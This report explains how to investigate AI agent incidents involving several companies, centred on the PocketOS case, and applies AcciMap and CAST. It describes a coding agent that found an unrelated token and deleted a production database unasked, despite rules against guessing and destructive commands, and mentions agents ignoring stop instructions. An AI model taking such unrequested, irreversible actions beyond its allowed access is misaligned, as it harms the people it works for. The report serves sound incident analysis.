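# Investigating AI agent incidents that involve a model provider, an integrator and a deployer

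## The companies behind an AI agent, and one incident that involved four of them

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, for example by editing files, running commands or sending requests to outside services. Unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes stay on the screen until a person acts on them, an agent can delete a database by mistake. Somebody then has to work out why, and usually no single company built or ran the whole system. One company trained the model, another built a product around it, a third deployed the product, and a fourth ran the service where the damage occurred. Each can change only its own part and holds only some of the evidence. Investigators can borrow methods from aviation and industrial safety, where accidents have long involved several companies, but first they need to know which part of an agent belongs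 to which company.

### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns a continuation of it. It keeps no memory between requests, so for every step of a task it receives one long text containing all the information it needs.

That text begins with the *system prompt*, instructions that the product's maker writes and users often never see. A system prompt can include a rule such as "do not run destructive commands". The rule only changes how likely the model is to produce each possible continuation, so it can make an action less likely but cannot block it.

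*Tools* are the operations that the model can request, such as reading a file, running a terminal command or calling a web service. The model writes each request in a fixed format. The *scaffolding*, which is ordinary program code around the model, parses the request, checks it against the user's settings, runs the command and adds the result to the text for the next step. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times in one task. Some settings make the scaffolding wait for a person's approval before it runs a command. Because the scaffolding sits between the request and the action, it can block actions that a system prompt can only discourage.

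*Credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that outside services accept as proof of permission. A typical one is an API token, a string of characters that a program sends with its commands to a service's API (the interface the service offers to other programs). The service grants the same access to any person or machine that sends the token. An agent that can run terminal commands and read a token on the disk can therefore do anything the token permits. If the token permits deleting databases, the agent can delete them even if its list of tools doesn't include one for that.

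### Four roles

The *model provider* trains the model and serves it to others. The *integrator* builds the agent product around the model, adding a system prompt, scaffolding and tools. The *deployer* uses the agent and gives it tasks, data and credentials. The *tool supplier* runs a service that the agent acts on, such as cloud hosting or payments.

| Role | What it controls | What it can see | What it normally cannot see |
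| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | The model's training and its tendency to refuse or ask | The text of each request and reply, for as long as it keeps them | What a command did, unless the result comes back in the next request |
| Integrator | System prompt, scaffolding, tools, default approval settings | The assembled inputs, the tool calls, the user's settings | How training shaped the model; the inside of the outside service |
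| Deployer | The task, the files and tokens within reach, its own written rules, its own backups | Its own machines and whatever the product displays | Often the full system prompt; how the tool supplier handles a request |
| Tool supplier | What each token permits, which requests need confirmation, whether a customer can undo them | The requests that arrive, with their tokens and times | The task, the model's output, often even the fact that an agent sent the request |

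Information can also pass through more companies' systems than the deployer may expect. When an agent reads a file, the scaffolding normally puts the contents into the next request to the model, so an access token in that file can pass through the integrator's and the model provider's systems before it reaches the tool supplier.

One company often fills more than one role. Anthropic trains the Claude models and also builds Claude Code, a coding agent. *'I broke something'* (Sead Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In that incident, the model provider and the integrator were the same firm. Replit sells a coding agent and also hosts the software that customers build with it, so it was both integrator and tool supplier when its agent deleted a customer's production database in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the agent's output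 had ruled out a rollback, but the customer, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data by hand. Because Replit held both roles, its chief executive could announce a planning-only mode for the agent as well as better rollback and separate development and production databases on the hosting side. When the integrator and the tool supplier are different companies, neither can make all of these changes alone.

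A company can also change roles or hold more than one. Cursor, a coding agent from the company Anysphere, runs other firms' models but also offers its own, Composer. A deal for SpaceX to acquire Cursor, covered on Stratechery's *Anysphere* page, would put it under the same owner as a model business. An investigator therefore has to assign the roles for each incident according to what each company did in it.

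The European Union's AI Act has its own terms for most of these roles. Under the Act, a model provider is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. An integrator is the "provider" of an AI system, and also a "downstream provider" because its system builds on a model. "Deployer" means nearly the same in the Act as here: someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act has no term for a tool supplier. Its closest provision requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with third parties that supply tools, services or components for that system. This may well not cover a cloud host that an agent only sends commands to, although the host has more direct control than any other role over whether a deletion is final.

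### Incidents and near misses

An *incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have led to harm but did not. Whether an event is an incident or a near miss may depend on a setting unrelated to the agent.

Investigators also need to distinguish cause, responsibility and liability. A company's action is a *cause* of harm if it helped bring the harm about. A company has *responsibility* if it must answer for its part in the outcome. It has *liability* if the law obliges it to pay compensation or a penalty. A developer who leaves a token in a file may have helped cause a deletion without being liable for it.

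### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it hosted its data with Railway, a cloud company, and its developers used Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was therefore the model provider, Cursor the integrator, PocketOS the deployer and Railway the tool supplier.

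The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on 25 April. The previous afternoon, a Friday, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of its system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send a single command to Railway's API. The command was `volumeDelete`, with the identifier of one volume, or virtual disk. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live production database.

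Crane put the time at nine seconds. He did not say what point he measured from, so the figure may cover only the request or also part of the search that led to it.

The next day was a Saturday, and people were arriving at rental counters to pick up cars that the rental firms had no record of. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

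Railway recovered the missing data within days. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Theo Farrant, Euronews, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on Monday 27 April. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Mason Leib, ABC News, 2026) gives the day as Sunday. A message sent late on Sunday in America, when it was already Monday in Europe, would explain both dates.

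Many reports also mistakenly describe a "30-hour outage." Crane wrote his post thirty hours after the deletion, when Railway still hadn't given him a clear answer about recovery. By then his customers were working again on old data, so the full outage was shorter than thirty hours, while the period with missing records was longer. Nobody has published the exact length of either.

The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose definition of an incident is close to the one above, runs a monitor that sorts news reports into incidents and hazards, events that could lead to harm. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classes the case as an incident because the harm was real and not merely possible. The later recovery does not change that, since the Saturday at the rental counters had already happened. (Software generates the monitor's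 entries, and this one files a car-rental software company under real estate.)

### What both sides accept

Railway replied on Tuesday 28 April with a blog post by one of its engineers, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post matches Crane's account of the central events. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The agent found the token on a PocketOS machine, and Railway's API carried out the command immediately, with no confirmation step and no way for the customer to undo it.

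Abdelwahab also confirmed that a tool supplier can tell little about a request from its own side. The request was properly authenticated, and the API treated it exactly as it would a request from an automated deployment script.

The two sides also agree that Railway's design had a gap. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API had no such period. Railway closed the gap within the week. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that API deletions can now be undone for 48 hours too, and gives this incident as the reason. If Railway had made the change a week earlier, the agent could still have sent the same command with the same token, but the harm would have lasted only until somebody at PocketOS noticed and undid the deletion, and the incident might have been a near miss.

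### Could PocketOS have used a narrower token?

Crane had created the token himself to add and remove custom web domains. He wrote that he had no idea it could also delete volumes, and that nothing warned him when he created it. He also wrote that Railway's tokens cannot be limited to particular operations, environments or resources, and that "every token is effectively root", the account that can do everything on a computer.

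Abdelwahab disagreed. He wrote that Railway had four levels of access: a whole account, one workspace, one project (down to a single environment), and OAuth, a separate scheme in which a user grants an application specific permissions. Crane's token was the first kind, which is the broadest. But Abdelwahab conceded that the creation page did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the job required.

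Railway's documentation does not clearly support either side. A copy of its *Use the Public API* guide from November 2025, five months before the incident, describes two kinds of token, team and personal. It warns that a personal token gives access to all of its owner's resources, but it does not mention project tokens.

Railway did offer project tokens, which were narrower than account tokens, but a customer could easily have missed them. In a support thread from about 2024, *API key with restricted scope?*, a user called pascal couldn't get a project token to work, and someone who was apparently a member of Railway's staff advised him to use an account token, the broadest kind, instead. He eventually found that project tokens needed a different, undocumented request header, and that the API rejected some queries made with them even inside their own project. Railway later accepted his correction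 to the documentation.

Crane was mostly right about limiting tokens by operation. Railway's *Public API* guide, as it stood in December 2026, distinguishes account, workspace and project tokens by *where* they work. It lists no token that can, say, manage domains and nothing else. In the thread *API Token Read Only Access*, which seems to predate the incident, mariocodesforfun asked for read-only tokens, and another user wanted them for peace of mind when working with AI agents. When dimau raised the question again in August 2026, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, the accepted answer was that Railway had no such tokens. OAuth is the exception. Railway's August 2026 instructions for agents and other automated clients list a "viewer" level for applications that a user approves in the browser.

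Railway's point that "the right scope existed" does not establish that using it would have saved the database. If Crane had picked a project token, it would have had to cover the production environment, because the domains he managed presumably belonged to live services. Railway does not limit tokens by operation, so that token might have permitted `volumeDelete` there as well. This is uncertain, because pascal's experience shows that project tokens do not work for every request, and neither side has published a test. A token that covered only staging would have saved the database if the volume belonged only to production, but it is doubtful that such a token could have done the job Crane needed.

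### Did the backups survive?

Crane wrote that Railway stores a volume's backups in the volume itself, so that one command destroyed both. He was relying on Railway's *Backups* page, which lists among its caveats that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The page included that sentence in February 2026 and still did in December. Some months before the incident, another customer, tlonny, had asked about this danger in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, worried that wiping the production volume by mistake would also delete its backups.

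Railway says it keeps both the backups that customers schedule and a separate set of "disaster backups", which it maintains offsite for every customer, whether or not they have configured anything. Abdelwahab added that the deletion had cascaded to the backup records and made the backups "look unavailable" on the website.

Railway is right to the extent that at least one usable copy survived, as the recovery shows. But Crane had no way of knowing that, and he acted reasonably on the information available to him. The *Backups* page describes only the copies that customers control, and at thirty hours Railway had not yet told him whether it could recover anything.

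It remains unclear whether the customer's own backups survived. Abdelwahab's wording suggests that they were still there but hidden, which is hard to reconcile with the caveat in the documentation. Railway has also not disclosed which copy it restored or how old that copy was. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported more cautiously that the data was recovered "apparently in full".

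It is also unclear how quickly Railway recovered the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane later praised him for it in similar terms. In his original post, however, Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted a reply in which Cooper said the event "1000% shouldn't be possible". Later in the same post, Crane complained that Cooper had not responded in public. Both accounts of the timing can be true if the 30 minutes began only when the two men spoke directly, a day or more after the deletion. In that case, most of the delay came from reaching someone who knew about the disaster backups and could use them.

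### How old was the "legacy" endpoint?

Cooper and Abdelwahab both called the endpoint that the agent used a legacy endpoint, but there is little evidence that it was an old one that customers should have stopped using. According to Abdelwahab's own post, the API has always executed requests immediately, and customers' automated scripts rely on this. The address in the agent's command differs from the one in the current documentation only in its domain ending.

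After the incident, sungkhum opened a support thread titled *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. A reply on Railway's behalf explains more plainly that website deletions and the API command took different paths, and only the website path had a grace period.

Crane also criticized a newer Railway product, a server that connects AI agents to Railway through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. Railway had promoted it the day before the deletion, and Crane wrote that it relied on the same unsafe permissions. But according to Abdelwahab, the customer logs in through the browser and chooses which projects to share, the tokens are short-lived, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. He even wrote that an agent could not "go rogue" there. That may be true of an agent with no other access to Railway. PocketOS's agent never used this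 server. It could run terminal commands and found a token on the disk, so the server's restrictions would not have stopped it.

### Cursor's safeguards and Anthropic's model

The public record contains much less about the other half of the system. Crane wrote that PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project configuration, that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, and that both failed. He also listed earlier cases in which Cursor agents had deleted files or ignored instructions to stop, including a bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025.

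But Crane did not publish the rules in full or say which of Cursor's protections were switched on. The wording in his post comes from the agent's reply when he asked it for an explanation, which headlines called a "confession". A model composes such a reply after the event, and it is not a record of what produced the action. The reply quotes two rules. One, in capitals, is never to guess. The other forbids destructive *git* commands, which are commands to the version-control system that tracks changes in code. Deleting a volume through a web API is not a git command. A sensible reader would extend the rule to cover it, as the agent's reply did, but an automatic filter that matched only git commands would have let it through. Farrant's report, like Crane's later summary, describes the git rule as a general ban on destructive commands, which makes the safeguard look broader than its published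 text.

It is also unclear whether a person could have stepped in. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent during the deletion and couldn't stop it. His own post includes neither claim. If the scaffolding had prompted him to approve the command and he had clicked yes, the case would look very different from one in which the command ran without a prompt.

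Cursor and Anthropic could clear up much of this. Leib reported on 29 April that ABC News had asked both companies for comment, but the report included no answer from either. Tom's Hardware, writing after the recovery, had seen no statement from them about their part in the deletion. Crane left the question of how much the model and the integrator each contributed for a later post, and described the incident as a failure of Cursor, Railway and backup design.

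The public record consists largely of two accounts, both from parties with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers and wrote his account while he still believed that three months of data were gone. Railway was defending its product to its other customers. The press coverage adds interviews and statements but hardly any independent observation, and it sometimes confuses the roles. Leib's article, for example, describes Cursor as Railway's own code editor. *Incident 1469*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, names Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers and PocketOS as both deployer and victim. The entry lists Railway's API among the implicated systems but does not name Railway among the companies. An automatic classifier recorded the main cause as "AI".

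### The records that would settle it

The open questions are mostly about ordinary facts, and for each one a company has, or once had, a record of the answer.

| Open question | Record that would answer it | Likely holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What was the task, and what was the credential mismatch? | The full trace of the session: inputs, model output, tool calls and results in order of time | Cursor and PocketOS; Anthropic for the model's inputs and outputs |
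| Why did an agent at work in staging have the identifier of a production volume? | The same trace, with the project's configuration on 24 April | PocketOS, Cursor, Railway |
| Did the scaffolding ask anyone to approve the command? | Cursor's approval settings and its log of approvals | Cursor and PocketOS |
| Which rules did the model receive? | The system prompt and PocketOS's project rules, word for word | Cursor and PocketOS |
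| What could the token do, and what did Crane see when he made it? | The token's entry in Railway's database, and the creation page as it looked on that day | Railway |
| What do the nine seconds cover, and did the agent look up the volume before deleting it? | Railway's log of every request made with that token | Railway |
| Which backup did Railway restore, and from what date? | The recovery log | Railway |
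| When did Railway's staff learn of the deletion, and who could authorise a recovery? | Support messages and internal alerts from 24 to 27 April | Railway and PocketOS |

The second question may be the most important. The agent told Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If they did, part of the explanation is how PocketOS had set up its project, or how Railway let it do so, and a token limited to staging might not have helped. If they did not, the agent must have picked up a production identifier somewhere, and the trace would show where.

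Railway, at least, seems able to reconstruct its part. Its API attaches a trace number to every error, and Railway tells customers that its support staff use that number to find the exact request. But the command on 24 April produced no error, and Railway has not said whether it logs successful requests in the same detail or how long it keeps those records.

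## AcciMap and contributing factors at several levels

An investigator with all of those records would still need a way to arrange them. Safety researchers often use AcciMap, a diagram of *contributing factors*, which are the decisions, conditions and actions that helped cause an incident. It places these factors on levels from government down to the physical event, with arrows linking causes to effects. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, developed AcciMap after several decades of work on hazardous industrial plants, and it is easiest to understand alongside his theory of how accidents develop.

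### How practice drifts towards an accident

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, treats safety as a problem of control spread over several levels. A government passes laws. Regulators and industry associations turn them into rules for particular kinds of workplace, companies turn the rules into policy, managers turn the policy into plans, and staff follow the plans to run a process that can hurt people or destroy property. Each level adds local detail that the level above could not have known. Rasmussen borrows a principle from control engineering: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Information should therefore travel back up the levels, through logs, operational reviews, incident reports and accident analyses, so that each level can see the effects of its decisions and correct them.

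The levels also change at different speeds, with technology changing faster than management and management faster than law. Rasmussen estimated that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules.

In Rasmussen's explanation of accidents, instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people keep adjusting how they work. They do so within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers cut costs to avoid economic failure, and staff save effort to avoid overwork. Both pressures tend to move work towards the safety boundary through many small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. A safety campaign can counter these pressures only while it lasts.

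Safeguards can hide this movement. When a system has several layers of defence, breaking one has no visible effect while the others hold, so nobody learns from it. How close one person is to an accident depends on what other people have done to the other defences. Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes equipment that the shipyard had added, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, the design of the berths at two ports and time pressure from operations managers. The people and organisations behind these causes were each solving a local problem and could not see the whole system. A single act then set off the capsizing, but Rasmussen argues that if somebody had prevented it, a different act would very likely have caused the accident later.

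Rasmussen's pressure towards least effort fits the PocketOS deletion well, because the easiest way to create a Railway token gave it more access than the job needed. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) calls the token "long-lived", so it had probably been on the developer's machine for some time without doing any harm. But there is no public evidence about budgets, deadlines or workload at any of the four companies, so it would be a guess to say that cost pressure moved them towards the edge of safe operation.

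### Building an Actor Map and an AcciMap

Rasmussen's 1997 paper includes an early AcciMap of a road accident in which a truck carrying dangerous goods went into a ditch and oil from its ruptured tank reached a drinking-water supply. The map's lower levels include the snow, the narrow road, another truck blocking the way and the driver's speed. Its higher levels include the transport company's schedules, competition, the tank supplier's design practice, the road-maintenance budget and national transport policy.

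Later users begin with an Actor Map, which places everyone and everything that could have influenced the event on the same levels. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), a guide for the British road-research organisation the RAC Foundation, the analyst then asks what each actor did, or failed to do, that influenced the outcome. The answers become the boxes of the AcciMap.

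HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, a set of instructions from an oil and gas industry group, gives a procedure for the rest:

1. Review the evidence about the incident.
2. Fill the bottom rows with the immediate causes, meaning physical events and what people did.
3. Take one of these causes, look for factors on higher levels that contributed to it, and draw the links.
4. Repeat this for every immediate cause.
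5. Check each link and fill any gaps, so that every chain reaches at least the level of an organisation.
6. Write at least one recommendation for each factor that somebody could change, and name the party that has to change it.

An arrow can run from A to B only if B would probably not have occurred without A, and B follows directly from A with no other factor needed in between. For example, an arrow could not run straight from a cut in the road budget to a truck in a ditch, because the state of the road belongs between them. HPOG also asks for wording that makes clear how things could have gone differently, such as "inadequate training" instead of "training", and asks that no individual be named at the organisational levels or above.

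Analysts need a lot of judgement to apply the word "probably" and to decide where to stop tracing causes. HPOG admits that a causal chain could in theory run back to the big bang. Analysts may also look for something to put in the upper rows just because they are blank. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* reports a similar concern about the bureau's own model, which critics thought was biased towards organisational causes. The bureau replies that the model only suggests candidates, and that investigators must test each one before they report it as a finding.

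### The Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe

The closest precedent with a full official investigation is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by an automated test vehicle on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. Uber's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. As with an AI agent, software chose the actions, one company had built its system on another's product, and a person was supposed to supervise.

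*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (November 2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) report on its investigation, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what Uber had designed the braking to handle, and the design relied on the operator to step in. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

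The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate measures against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed two factors outside the company. Herzberg, whose blood tested positive for drugs that can impair judgement, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee automated-vehicle testing.

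The report also describes Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which makes her lapse partly a predictable result of how Uber ran its tests. The NTSB still ranked her lapse first because an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That is true, but working brakes might have done the same.

By law the NTSB does not assign blame, and nobody may use its report as evidence in a civil action for damages. It sent its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of motor vehicle administrators, and none to the operator. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge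 sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Eight methods applied to the same crash

Stanton's guide was part of a project to improve how Britain investigates road collisions, and it also became a journal paper. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight accident-analysis methods to the Tempe crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* and compared them on four groups of criteria. Besides AcciMap, the methods included fault tree analysis, which breaks an accident down into combinations of component failures, and STAMP-CAST, which is used to find failures of control.

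| Group of criteria | What it covers | Best-rated methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic | Rasmussen's six levels, from equipment to government | AcciMap and STAMP-CAST, with all six |
| Theoretical | Seven principles of accident causation taken from Rasmussen, such as multiple actors, feedback between levels and drift towards danger | AcciMap, with six of seven |
| Methodological | Reliability, validity, complexity, need for experts, traceability, fit to road crashes, built-in classification of factors | AcciMap and fault tree analysis |
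| Practical | Ease of use, time, training, simplicity of the result, tools, evidence of practical impact | AcciMap |

Their Actor Map contains 19 actors on eight levels, two more than Rasmussen's usual six. The actors include organisations, people, and objects such as the bicycle and the median. The AcciMap built from it has 39 decisions, actions and events, many at levels above the driver. Those near the top include the absence of technical standards from two standards bodies and a legal framework that allowed tests on public roads. California had revoked the registrations of Uber's test vehicles in a dispute over permits, and Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test there instead. The factors inside Uber include the decision to disable Volvo's safety system, eight-hour shifts with one driver, and a display that the driver had to watch and use to tag events while watching the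 road.

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap because it did best overall, and they cited earlier comparisons in other fields that also favoured it. It was also the easiest to adopt, since it needed little training and only pen and paper.

However, the scoring favoured AcciMap from the start. Two of the four groups come straight from Rasmussen's 1997 paper, on which AcciMap is also based, and the study concedes that AcciMap's success on the seven principles is no surprise. The researchers did the practical ratings themselves. The evidence for AcciMap's reliability and validity rated only "medium", against "high" for fault trees. AcciMap missed only one principle, the drift from safe to unsafe practice that is central to Rasmussen's theory, because a static diagram cannot show movement over time. The results are a good reason to try AcciMap on an agent incident, but they do not show that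 it would work better than STAMP-CAST.

The Tempe map also shows the risk of working from early evidence. Stanton and colleagues finished their analysis before the NTSB did, using a short preliminary report and press coverage. They wrote that the vehicle had identified the pedestrian on its third attempt and that the road had no lighting. The NTSB later found that the system never classified her correctly and that street lights lit the road. One box in the map reads "Driver watching The Voice", a television programme. The paper's timeline notes that Vasquez disputed this, but the diagram does not mark the box as disputed.

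### An AcciMap of the PocketOS deletion

An AcciMap of PocketOS can have the same weakness, since most of the public evidence comes from Crane and Railway. The version below therefore labels each factor. A factor is *documented* if both sides agree on it, a published record supports it, or it comes from a company's statement about its own conduct. It is *disputed* if Crane and Railway disagree about it, and *inferred* if it follows from what happened but no published record shows it directly. The labels only cover whether a factor existed, so the arrows have to show whether it contributed to the harm.

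| Level | Anthropic (model provider) | Cursor (integrator) | PocketOS (deployer) | Railway (tool supplier) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law and regulation | Nothing established | Nothing established | Nothing established | No rule required an undo period for API deletions (inferred) |
| Company management | Nothing published | Advertised guardrails encouraged customers to rely on them (inferred) | The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old (documented) | The API was still designed around engineers and their scripts while more customers were using agents (documented) |
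| Design and operations | Training left the model liable to take a destructive step without asking (inferred) | No effective check stood between the model's request and the terminal (inferred) | A token for managing domains lay in a file that the agent could read (documented). A production volume's identifier was within reach of staging work (inferred) | API deletions were immediate (documented). The token page did not make the token's power obvious (documented). No suitable narrower token existed (disputed) |
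| Actions and events | The model requested a deletion that nobody had asked for (documented) | The scaffolding ran the command (documented) | The staging environment had a credential mismatch (documented) | The server accepted the token and deleted the volume (documented). The customer's own backups went with it (disputed) |

A table cannot show arrows, so the text has to describe the links. It helps to treat the deletion on Friday and the missing bookings on Saturday as separate outcomes, because some factors lead to only one of them.

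The exposed token led to the deletion. Without it, the agent would have needed another equally powerful credential, and nobody has suggested that it could have reached one. The token's broad scope is less strongly linked to the deletion, since a project token that covered production might have allowed the same command.

The missing undo period leads only to the lost bookings. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so if he could have reversed the deletion himself, his customers would probably have had their records by Saturday morning. The old backup leads to the same outcome. With a copy from Thursday night stored outside Railway, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings.

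Other factors look relevant but fail the test. Railway promoted its server for AI agents, but Crane's agent never used that server. Railway's Guardrails feature lets administrators block certain actions by other team members. According to Abdelwahab, its two policies at the time covered public domains and network proxies, so turning it on would not have protected the volume.

The links to the model and the integrator are harder to test. Because a system prompt only influences the model, an investigator can't tell from one run whether a better rule would have prevented this deletion. An approval prompt in the scaffolding could have stopped it, but only if a person had read and refused the command.

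Drawing the map also leads an investigator to look for information that should have moved upwards. Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) documents one case, in which another customer's volume disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, that this was in the API documentation, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Yet Railway later recovered PocketOS's volume after the same command.

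The employee who replied treated the loss as documented behaviour rather than a design fault. Railway changed the API within about four days of the PocketOS deletion, so eleven days would have been enough if the earlier loss had prompted the same decision. It is unclear exactly when the employee replied, or whether the report reached anyone who could make that decision. The publicity around PocketOS may also have made the change far more urgent. Still, the thread somewhat supports Rasmussen's claim that removing one trigger only postpones an accident. If Crane's agent had never found the token, another customer's script or agent could have sent the same command.

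### A layer is not a level

AcciMap was easier to apply to the Tempe crash than to the PocketOS incident. Uber built the driving system, ran the tests and employed the operator, so most of the chain of command from company policy to the operator was inside one firm, with state and federal authorities above it. Uber's managers could have ordered a second operator into the car. The four companies in the PocketOS incident are connected by contracts, terms of service and APIs rather than a chain of command. Anthropic cannot order Cursor to add an approval step, for example, and Cursor cannot tell Railway how to design its tokens.

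It is therefore important to distinguish levels from layers. A *level* is a rank of authority, such as a regulator, a manager or an operator. A *layer* is one company's place in the chain of suppliers behind an agent. Stacking the layers as if they were levels, with Anthropic at the top and Railway at the bottom, would imply that each company directs the one below it. It would also put each company in a single row, so the diagram would not show the difference between a decision by a company's management and an action by its software.

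Separate columns avoid both problems, and Rasmussen's own work has a precedent for them. His Zeebrugge diagram sets ship design, harbour design, cargo management and vessel operation side by side. Another of his diagrams covers conflicts in shipping, including shipowners' influence over the classification societies that certify ships. He notes there that competition had neutralised some of the bodies meant to keep shipowners in check. Stanton and colleagues describe AcciMap's structure as a heterarchy, meaning a network without a single top, so the method does not require one chain of command.

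The columns also fix a problem with HPOG's categories. HPOG classes a factor as external if it is beyond the control of the organisations involved, and as organisational if it is within their control. Railway's instant deletion was beyond PocketOS's control but within Railway's. An investigator who worked only for PocketOS could label it "external" and recommend only better backups. With a column for Railway, the investigator would record the same factor as Railway's design decision, and HPOG's last step would require a recommendation to Railway. The entry in the AI Incident Database loses this information because it lists Railway's API among the systems but not Railway among the companies.

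The columns cannot show how one company could have influenced another. A manager can instruct an engineer in the same column, but a customer in another column can only ask for a feature, go elsewhere or stop paying, and a supplier can set terms of use or cut off access. Railway's customers had asked for narrower tokens without getting them. A buyer can even disable a supplier's safety feature, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency braking. The connection between Uber and Volvo was arguably the most important one between companies in the Tempe crash. Yet although Volvo appears on the Actor Map, the AcciMap has no box for anything Volvo decided or knew. An AcciMap arrow means only that one thing helped to cause another, so it doesn't show whether the company at its tail had the power or the information to act differently.

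The agent's action doesn't fit into a single column either. The table puts the request under Anthropic and its execution under Cursor, which is a little arbitrary. The request came from Anthropic's model but also depended on Cursor's system prompt, PocketOS's project rules and whatever the agent had already read. A single box across all three columns would be more accurate, but it would show less clearly which company should change something.

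The number of factors in a column is a poor measure of how much a company contributed. Railway's column is the fullest partly because Railway published the most about its own system, while Anthropic's and Cursor's columns contain mostly inferences and blanks because those companies stayed silent. If blank cells counted as a clean record, companies would benefit from staying silent. An investigator should therefore use different marks for cells that are empty because nobody has answered and cells that are still empty after a proper search.

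## CAST and inadequate control

The arrows in an AcciMap show which factors helped to cause which, but not whether the company behind a factor had the power to act differently or the information to see that it should. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built an accident model around that power and information, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens when a system breaks a *safety constraint*, a limit it has to stay within, because nothing enforced that limit. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is her procedure for investigating accidents using STAMP.

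### An accident without a broken part

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures and tried to prevent the next one with stronger parts, backups and barriers. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that this approach misses a growing number of accidents in which every part does what its designers intended but the combination is dangerous. In her view, software makes such accidents more common because a program does not wear out and carries out its instructions even in situations its designers did not foresee.

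Her example is the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst. They warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. An automatic protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare that burns off waste gas. Every protective device worked as designed, but closing the outlet trapped the gas, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

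The operators had turned up the heat when it was already too high. Leveson explains that they thought the reactor was warming too slowly because their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They also had no training in starting the plant, and they expected alarms during a restart. Like the designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

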